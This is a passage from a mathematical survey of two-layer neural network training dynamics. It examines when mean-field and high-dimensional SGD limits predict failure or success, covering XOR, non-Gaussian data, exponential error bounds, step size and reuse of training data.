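The designed failure depends on the missing output weights. With its corners rounded off, the activation meets the conditions that Petit and colleagues place on bounded activations, and the Gaussian clouds meet their conditions on the data. If every weight vector has collapsed to zero but the output weights can adjust, the output weights will average zero, since that is the best constant output, and the risk will be 1. When the offset is zero, the function $h$ is then about $0.06$ at length 0.1 and $-0.24$ at length 0.4. A short neuron with a negative output weight, such as $-1$,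 therefore has negative potential, and the dip that traps a neuron with output weight 1 helps it escape. A longer neuron with a positive output weight also has negative potential and can escape.

### What infinite width can hide

Petit and colleagues prove that if the infinite network converges, every sufficiently wide finite network trained by gradient flow ends within any chosen distance of the lowest risk. This holds because the infinite network comes close to that risk at some finite time, a wide enough network stays close to the infinite one until then, and gradient flow cannot raise the risk afterwards. The theorem gives no estimate of the required width.

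The designed example shows how large such a width could be. At $\kappa=0.1$ and $d=320$, a neuron escapes the collapse only if its weight vector starts longer than about 0.196, where the ridge lies. The squared length of a starting vector is $\kappa^2/d$ times a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom. A standard bound on the tail of that distribution gives

$$\Pr(\|w\|>r)\le\exp\Bigl\{-\frac d2\,(z-1-\log z)\Bigr\},\qquad z=\Bigl(\frac r\kappa\Bigr)^2.$$

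Here $z\approx3.84$, so the probability is below about $e^{-239}$, or $10^{-103}$. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so the infinite network contains such neurons, but a finite network would need more than $10^{103}$ neurons to contain even one on average. With $d=40$ the bound would be about $10^{-13}$, so the problem grows quickly with dimension.

In this example, even infinite width would not help. The activation takes values between $-4$ and $7.5$, so with fixed output weights, a share $p$ of the neurons can change the output by at most $11.5p$. Trainable output weights remove this cap, but a small share can still take a long time to change the output by a fixed amount. If the activation is bounded, the share's output weights must grow to order $1/p$. They grow at most linearly, so this takes a time of order $1/p$. For activations like GELU, the exponential growth in the second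 construction reduces the time to order $\log(1/p)$. A guarantee for the infinite network is therefore most informative when the escape region contains a substantial share of the starting neurons.

### Wide networks on XOR

On XOR, each useful direction attracts about a quarter of the neurons, so moderate width should be enough. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proves this for inputs with $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, where the class is $+1$ if the first two coordinates differ and the other $d-2$ are noise. After rescaling the inputs so that the cluster centres have length 1, each noise coordinate has variance $\frac12$, much larger than in the tight clusters for which Ben Arous and colleagues derive their formula.

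The network has ReLU neurons without biases, and SGD trains both layers together with cross-entropy loss. The output weights start small, with random signs. Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, so the neurons evolve almost independently. Each neuron's initial component along the direction determined by its output weight is only about $1/\sqrt d$ of the neuron's length. This component grows exponentially, so it dominates the neuron after a training time of order $\log d$. At that point, each of the four clusters has at least a tenth of all neurons pointing strongly towards it.

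In the second phase, the network's errors shrink and the neurons influence one another. The cluster with the weakest correct output produces the largest error, so its neurons grow fastest and the four clusters become balanced. A neuron that points towards a cluster gains a larger output weight, which makes its hidden weights grow faster, and this in turn increases the output weight. This feedback keeps the useful neurons ahead of the rest. Glasgow notes that the proof would not work with fixed output weights, because the other neurons might then grow just as fast, but this does not show that training would fail.

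*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* extends the method to Gaussian inputs, where the class depends only on the signs of the first two coordinates. The neurons now differ too much to analyse one by one, so the proof tracks the average strength of four blocks of neurons, one per direction. For the second phase, it uses an idealised gradient that depends only on those two coordinates and keeps the blocks exactly balanced.

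| | Glasgow | *Neuron Block Dynamics* |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every coordinate $\pm1$ | Gaussian |
| Width | Between a power of $\log d$ and a power of $d$ | A power of $d$ |
| Examples per step | At least $d$ times a power of $\log d$ | At least $d$ times a power of $\log d$ |
| Examples in total | $d$ times a power of $\log d$ | $d$ times a power of $\log d$ |
| Final loss | Tends to zero as $d$ grows | At most a multiple of $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$ |

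The number of examples is close to the best possible for a method that, like SGD, does not depend on the choice of coordinate axes. A linear approximation to the network around its starting weights would need about $d^2$ examples. Both theorems assume that each step averages over a large batch of fresh examples. Glasgow leaves open whether the same result holds for SGD with one example per step.

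The bound on the loss for Gaussian inputs falls extremely slowly as the number of input coordinates $d$ grows. The expression $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$ is about 0.62 when $d$ is a million and still 0.43 when $d$ is $10^{100}$. The accompanying classification result is more useful. For any fixed $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and large enough $d$, the trained network classifies a new input correctly with high probability if its first two coordinates both have absolute value greater than $\epsilon$. About 85% of inputs meet this condition with $\epsilon=0.1$, and about 98% with $\epsilon=0.01$.

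Networks with four neurons, which fail from most starts when the clusters are tight, are too narrow for either theorem. The theorems do not specify how many neurons are enough for a particular $d$, because they leave the powers of $\log d$ and $d$ unspecified. In the low-noise formula, the chance that some cluster has no neuron is about $4(\frac34)^N$, which falls below $1/d$ once $N$ exceeds roughly $3.5\log(4d)$, or at 27 neurons for $d=500$. This suggests that a width of order $\log d$ is enough to make it unlikely that a cluster has no neuron, and that the higher powers in the theorems come from controlling the noise and the interactions between neurons.

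## How far a prediction can be trusted

The predictions of failure describe an idealised training run in which the data distribution is known exactly, the network or the input dimension is infinitely large, the steps are tiny, and no example is used twice. Real training meets none of these conditions, and some predictions are much more reliable than others when applied to it.

### Data that are not Gaussian

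Calculating the surface $\Psi$ requires $V$ and $U$, which are expectations under the true data distribution. For Gaussian clouds, they are integrals with known formulas. For photographs or medical records, the distribution is unknown, so one would have to estimate both functions from a sample. It therefore matters how strongly a prediction depends on the details of the distribution.

*Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* shows that, for networks with a fixed number of neurons and many input coordinates, predictions made for Gaussian noise can also hold for other noise. The result covers two mixtures with the same class centres and proportions. One has Gaussian noise, and in the other the noise in each coordinate is drawn independently from another distribution with the same mean and variance. If the noise has enough finite moments and the activation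 is smooth enough, the summary statistics follow the same differential equation in both cases.

The reason is the central limit theorem. A neuron responds to the projection $\langle w,x\rangle$, a sum of $d$ independent terms, which is nearly normal if no single term dominates. The result therefore requires the class centres and the starting weights to be spread over many coordinates, with no entry larger than $d^{-1/2+\zeta}$ for some $\zeta<\frac18$. Most of the proof shows that SGD keeps the weights this spread out for a number of steps proportional to $d$.

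Without this condition the result is false. Suppose each coordinate of the noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For a weight vector of length 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle w,x\rangle^4=3-2\sum_i w_i^4.$$

The fourth moment of an input's projection onto a unit vector is 3 if the input is Gaussian. If the input's coordinates are random signs, it is 2.996 for a vector spread evenly over 500 coordinates, but 1 for a vector with all its weight on one coordinate. The paper's counterexample is phase retrieval, which means recovering a vector from squared projections. There, a start concentrated on a few coordinates leads to different limiting equations for different noise. The theorem also doesn't cover the XOR task that Glasgow analysed, because the class in that task depends on only two coordinates.

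Two other restrictions matter for the forecasts in earlier sections. The theorem covers a smoothed ReLU but not ReLU itself, which Ben Arous and colleagues use, though the corner at zero probably makes little difference. The proof also requires the coordinates of the noise to be independent, which is a more serious restriction because neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly correlated.

Noise distributions that give the same limiting equations may still give different failure rates. Near a stationary point the equation's drift is almost zero, so corrections of size $1/\sqrt d$, which the limit discards, can determine where the weights go. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* proves for a regression task with one neuron that these corrections depend on the third moment of the noise. The paper does not work out the effect of skewed noise in the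 XOR task, but such noise might bias which cluster a neuron finds. That depends on the signs of the weights' components along the cluster centres, which start at order $1/\sqrt d$. If seven in ten of the neurons with positive output weights went to $\mu$, instead of half, the chance of success at width 4 would fall from 9.4% to 7.9%.

Correlated noise can also make the description much larger. *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi, 2026) studies Gaussian classes whose noise is stronger in some directions than in others. It proves that one-pass SGD still follows deterministic equations as $d$ grows, provided the covariance matrices of the classes share the same eigenvectors. But a short list of summary statistics is generally no longer enough, because the overlaps in each eigenvector direction evolve at their own rate. Two neurons with fixed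 output weights and two classes centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ require five numbers per direction. At $d=500$, that makes 2,500 numbers to describe a network with 1,000 hidden weights, unless many directions have the same variances and can be grouped.

Their worked examples are linear classifiers, so they contain no spurious solutions of the kind discussed here, but they do show that the shape of the noise changes what SGD learns. When a large fraction of the directions have no noise, the weights align mainly with the part of the class centres that lies in those directions.

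Predicting the collapse in Mei and colleagues' designed example requires hardly any knowledge of the data. The pull on very short weight vectors is inward for any inputs whose projections stay below 0.5, where the activation starts to rise. The position of the barrier, however, depends on how often the projections exceed 0.5, and hence on the data distribution.

### An error bound that grows exponentially

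Mei and colleagues give an explicit bound on the distance between SGD and the distributional dynamics. Let $D$ be the number of weights per neuron and $\varepsilon$ the step-size parameter. Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$, the difference between the two risks stays below

$$C e^{CT}\,\sqrt{\max(1/N,\varepsilon)}\,\Bigl[\sqrt{D+\log(N/\varepsilon)}+z\Bigr]$$

up to time $T$. The constant $C$ depends on the size and smoothness of the activation, on $V$ and $U$, and on the step-size schedule. The square root in front reflects the two approximations, a finite sample of neurons instead of a density and finite random steps instead of a smooth flow.

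For the designed example, $D=320$ and $N=800$. The step sizes correspond to $\varepsilon\approx2.2\times10^{-7}$, so $1/N$ is the larger of the two terms, and its square root is 0.035. The bracket is about 18.5 even without $z$. Multiplying the square root by the bracket gives 0.65, before multiplying by the constant and the exponential.

Ten million steps correspond to $T\approx2.15$. If $C$ were 1, the bound at the end of the run would be about 5.6, almost as large as the gap between the two outcomes, 7.25 and nearly zero. If $C$ were 2, the bound would be about 97, which is more than the largest possible squared error on a single input, 72. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require about 2.6 million neurons if $C$ were 1, or about 800 million neurons and smaller steps if $C$ were 2.

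Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to these runs. It requires a bounded step-size schedule, but $\xi(t)=t^{-1/4}$ is unbounded near $t=0$. It also requires the gradient of $V$ to change gradually, but the surface has a sharp tip at zero weights. Rounding off the tip would satisfy the second condition, but the curvature there would be very large, which would make $C$ large too.

The equation closely matches SGD in experiments, but the bound does not explain why. The actual errors are much smaller than the worst case. For example, in the run that starts at $\kappa=0.4$, the initial risk of 800 randomly drawn neurons is on average only about 0.002 higher than the risk of the density.

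To see where the exponential comes from, compare each neuron in the real network with a partner that starts at the same place and follows the limiting equation. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance vector between them. To first order, with $\xi=\frac12$,

$$\dot\Delta_i\approx-A_i\Delta_i-\frac1N\sum_j C_{ij}\Delta_j+\text{small errors},$$

where $A_i$ is the Hessian of $\Psi$ at the partner's position and $C_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[\nabla\sigma_*(x;\theta_i)\nabla\sigma_*(x;\theta_j)^{\mathsf T}]$ describes how a displacement of neuron $j$ pushes neuron $i$. In a bowl of $\Psi$ the first term shrinks the error, and on a ridge it makes the error grow. The standard proof replaces both terms by the worst case over all neurons and all times, as if every neuron spent the whole run on the sharpest ridge.

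Mei and colleagues do not expect a better bound at this level of generality, because the theorem has to cover unstable dynamics, which occur in their example. At $d=320$, starting scales between about 0.18 and 0.21 put a noticeable number of neurons on each side of the ridge near 0.196, where a tiny error can send a neuron to the wrong side. At $\kappa=0.1$, the neurons go straight into the bowl, and errors die out.

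The exponential disappears under suitable conditions. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) tracks the error of each neuron in a student network that learns from a teacher with finitely many neurons. All weight vectors have length 1. The theorem has two central conditions. Close to a teacher neuron, the surface must be bowl-shaped, with a curvature at least proportional to the remaining error. Elsewhere, the effect of disturbing one neuron on the others must be at most of order $1/T$ on average.

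The second condition is included because errors can spread from one neuron to another. One neuron's error may grow moderately as that neuron leaves a saddle, then disturb a second neuron, whose error grows when it leaves a saddle later. Over a long enough chain, this moderate growth compounds into exponential growth. If the neurons are widely dispersed until they reach the teacher, they hardly influence one another and no such chain forms.

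Under these conditions, and some on symmetry and smoothness, the error is at most a power of $d$ and $t$ divided by the square root of the smaller of the width and the number of training examples. Glasgow and colleagues verify the conditions for a teacher with a single neuron and certain even polynomial activations. In this setting, the signal near a random start is so weak that training time grows like $d^{(k-2)/2}$, where $k\ge4$ is the lowest degree in the activation's expansion in Hermite polynomials. The older bound would require a width exponential in that time.

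The theorem requires at least $d^{13k}$ neurons, which is about $10^{130}$ for $k=4$ and $d=320$. Glasgow and colleagues do not believe all their conditions are necessary, so the true requirement may be far lower. The theorem is also better suited to predicting success than failure, because in a typical spurious solution many neurons gather away from the teacher's weights and influence one another strongly, which violates the second condition.

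### Steps that are not small

The limiting equations of Mei and colleagues assume that the steps shrink to zero. In high dimension $d$, a small step can still be too large for the equations to apply. When a step adds a random vector $u$ to a weight vector $w$, the squared length of $w$ changes by $2\langle w,u\rangle+\|u\|^2$. With step size $\delta$, the term $\|u\|^2$ is typically of order $\delta^2d$. Over $1/\delta$ steps, these terms add up to order $\delta d$, which vanishes if $\delta$ is much smaller than $1/d$ but not if $\delta=c/d$ for a constant $c$.

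Ben Arous and colleagues call the scaling $\delta=c/d$ critical. At this scaling the effective dynamics contain an extra drift term, the corrector, which is absent from gradient descent on the population risk. The corrector can move stationary points and create new ones.

Their clearest example is not a classifier but the estimation of a hidden unit vector $v$. For $k=2$, each observation is a matrix with entries $\gamma v_iv_j$ plus independent standard normal noise, and $\gamma$ measures the strength of the signal. For $k=3$ it is a three-way array with entries $\gamma v_iv_jv_l$ plus noise. SGD fits a vector $x$ by the square loss. Let $m=\langle x,v\rangle$, and let $r$ be the length of the part of $x$ perpendicular to $v$. In the limit,

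$$\dot m=2km\bigl[\gamma m^{k-2}-(m^2+r^2)^{k-1}\bigr],\qquad \frac{d}{dt}r^2=-4k(m^2+r^2)^{k-1}(r^2-c).$$

With very small steps, $c=0$ and the useless part $r$ disappears. At the critical scaling, noise keeps adding to $r$, so $r^2$ tends to $c$ instead.

In the matrix case, the informative solutions are $m=\pm\sqrt{\gamma-c}$, which exist only if $\gamma>c$. With a signal strength of $\gamma=0.8$, training ends at $m=0$ for $c=1$ and at a useful estimate, $m\approx\pm0.55$, for $c=0.5$. The small-step equations would wrongly predict success at $c=1$.

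With three-way arrays, even some informed starts fail. The stationary points with $r^2=c$ and $m>0$ satisfy $\gamma m=(m^2+c)^2$, which has two solutions if the signal is strong enough. The smaller solution is unstable and acts as a barrier. The values for $\gamma=4$ are as follows.

| Step-size constant $c$ | Barrier: starts with $r^2=c$ and smaller $m$ lose the signal | Informative solution |
|---|---|---|
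| 1 | 0.296 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 1.54 |

At $c=1$, SGD loses the direction $v$ even from a start with $m=0.25$, which is already noticeably aligned with it. The barrier tends to zero as $c$ does, so smaller steps remove this failure, but they require more examples because a unit of time takes $d/c$ of them.

In the two-cluster classification task, the corrector is far weaker. If $1/\lambda$ is again the noise variance, it adds

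$$\frac{c\,a_ia_j}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-y)^2\,\mathbf 1\{\text{neurons } i \text{ and } j \text{ both active}\}\bigr]$$

to the equation for $R_{ij}$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to class 1. At a failed solution with equal output weights and $\alpha=0.1$, this keeps the squared perpendicular length of each neuron at roughly $0.07\,c/\lambda$. For $\lambda=100$ and $c=1$ that is a thousandth of the neuron's squared component along $\mu$. The step size hardly affects this failure.

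The same kind of estimate works for the designed example. Near zero, the average pull shortens a weight vector by $7.18\,s$ per step of size $s$, while the scatter adds about $81{,}000\,s^2$ to its squared length. The two effects balance at a length of about $5{,}600\,s$. By the end of the ten million steps, this length has fallen to 0.001, so the neurons should look completely collapsed, as they did. With a constant step size of $10^{-4}$, ten times the first step of the run, the balance would be at about 0.56, well beyond the barrier at 0.196. The pull could then no longer hold the neurons near zero, so the prediction of collapse would be unreliable.

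Larger steps can thus destroy a good solution in one task and free the weights from a bad one in another. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that at the critical scaling, the population risk fluctuates near stationary regions and the weights can escape them, while smaller steps leave the weights stuck. A forecast has to specify the step size, and a step counts as small only if it is small compared with $1/d$.

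### Examples used more than once

Most practical training goes through the same data many times. The average step then follows the gradient of the training loss, which can differ from the gradient of the population risk.

*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyses this case for regression on $n$ fixed examples with noisy labels. The target depends on only one direction of the input. The network has $N$ neurons with hidden weight vectors of length 1 and trainable output weights, and $n/(Nd)$ stays fixed as $n$, $N$ and the input dimension $d$ grow. The analysis uses dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics, and replaces the fitting errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance. The predictions from this approximation agree well with SGD on actual networks.

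When the output weights start at a size independent of $N$, training has three phases. In the first, which lasts for a time of order one, the network learns the relevant direction, and training and test error fall together. During the long second phase, the training error declines slowly and the test error barely changes. After a time of order $N$, the network begins to fit the noise. The training error goes to zero, the test error rises, and the network loses the direction it had learned. Montanari and Urbani call this last phase "feature unlearning".

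The late phase is slow because fitting noise requires large output weights. Bartlett proved that a network cannot match random labels on many examples if the average size of its output weights is small. The average must reach order $\sqrt N$, which takes gradient descent a time of order $N$. Wider networks therefore overfit later, even though they have more weights.

The one-pass equations remain a fair guide for forecasting in the early phase, while training and test error agree. On Montanari and Urbani's time scale, with 0.3 examples per hidden weight, the designed runs lasted about 16 units, compared with a width of 800. That ratio would give 76,800 examples, so ten million steps would amount to about 130 passes. If the same time scales applied to that task, training would still be far from the overfitting phase after 130 passes.

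When training reuses data, a network can end with zero training loss and a high test error, even though its test error was much lower earlier. A forecast of the final state alone would not show the best time to stop.

The scale of the starting weights can also cause a failure that does not occur in one-pass training. If the output weights start at order $\sqrt N$ and above a certain threshold, the network fits all the training labels without learning the relevant direction. The hidden weights move a long way, but perpendicular to that direction. The test error then plateaus no lower than that of the best linear function. More data per weight raises the threshold, so this failure is overfitting rather than a spurious solution.

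Two of the earlier failures should still occur when SGD reuses training inputs, because neither depends on whether an input is new. One is the collapse in the designed example. The other is the fixed ratio of weights between two neurons at the same cluster in the two-cluster task without noise. The argument for the fixed ratio no longer holds exactly when the clusters are noisy and the data set is small.

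Glasgow and colleagues also train on a fixed sample, and the one-pass description still holds until training succeeds. But they assume at least $d^{11k}$ examples, which makes the training loss nearly equal to the population risk.

### Prediction or a cheaper simulation

Mei and colleagues had to integrate the reduced equation numerically to find where each starting point leads, because their stability theorem doesn't give a useful size for a basin. It is debatable whether this counts as prediction.

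The computation is a strong reason not to call this a prediction, because it is itself a training run. Moving the 400 lengths with which Mei and colleagues represent the density amounts to gradient descent on a network of 400 neurons with one weight each. This takes much less computation than the original, with about 40 million updates of a length compared with 2.6 trillion updates of a weight, but each new starting scale still requires a new run. The result also does not by itself explain why the start belongs to one basin or the other.

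The calculation is still a prediction, not merely a simulation of training. It uses no training examples and no random steps, and one solution covers every sufficiently wide network, whatever examples it draws, rather than a single SGD run. Its result could also have been wrong. Astronomers likewise predict the positions of planets by integrating equations.

How far a prediction can be trusted depends largely on how much the equation simplifies the problem. For XOR with tight clusters, counting signs gives $3/32$ without any integration. For the designed example, an inequality shows that the small start collapses, and a comparison of risks shows that the large one cannot. These are full predictions, and they also explain the outcome. The spurious solutions of ReLU students are at the other extreme. Huang and colleagues calculated the final risks in advance, but they had to sample random starts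 to find how often training reaches each solution. When the noise differs in every direction, the deterministic equations can even have more unknowns than the network has weights.

Glasgow and colleagues give stability conditions that would justify trusting the limit, and they describe these conditions as verifiable by solving the limiting dynamics. In their one-neuron example, they verify the conditions by proof. For a new task without such a proof, one would have to compute the forecast first and then check whether the predicted path is stable enough for a finite network to stay close to it.
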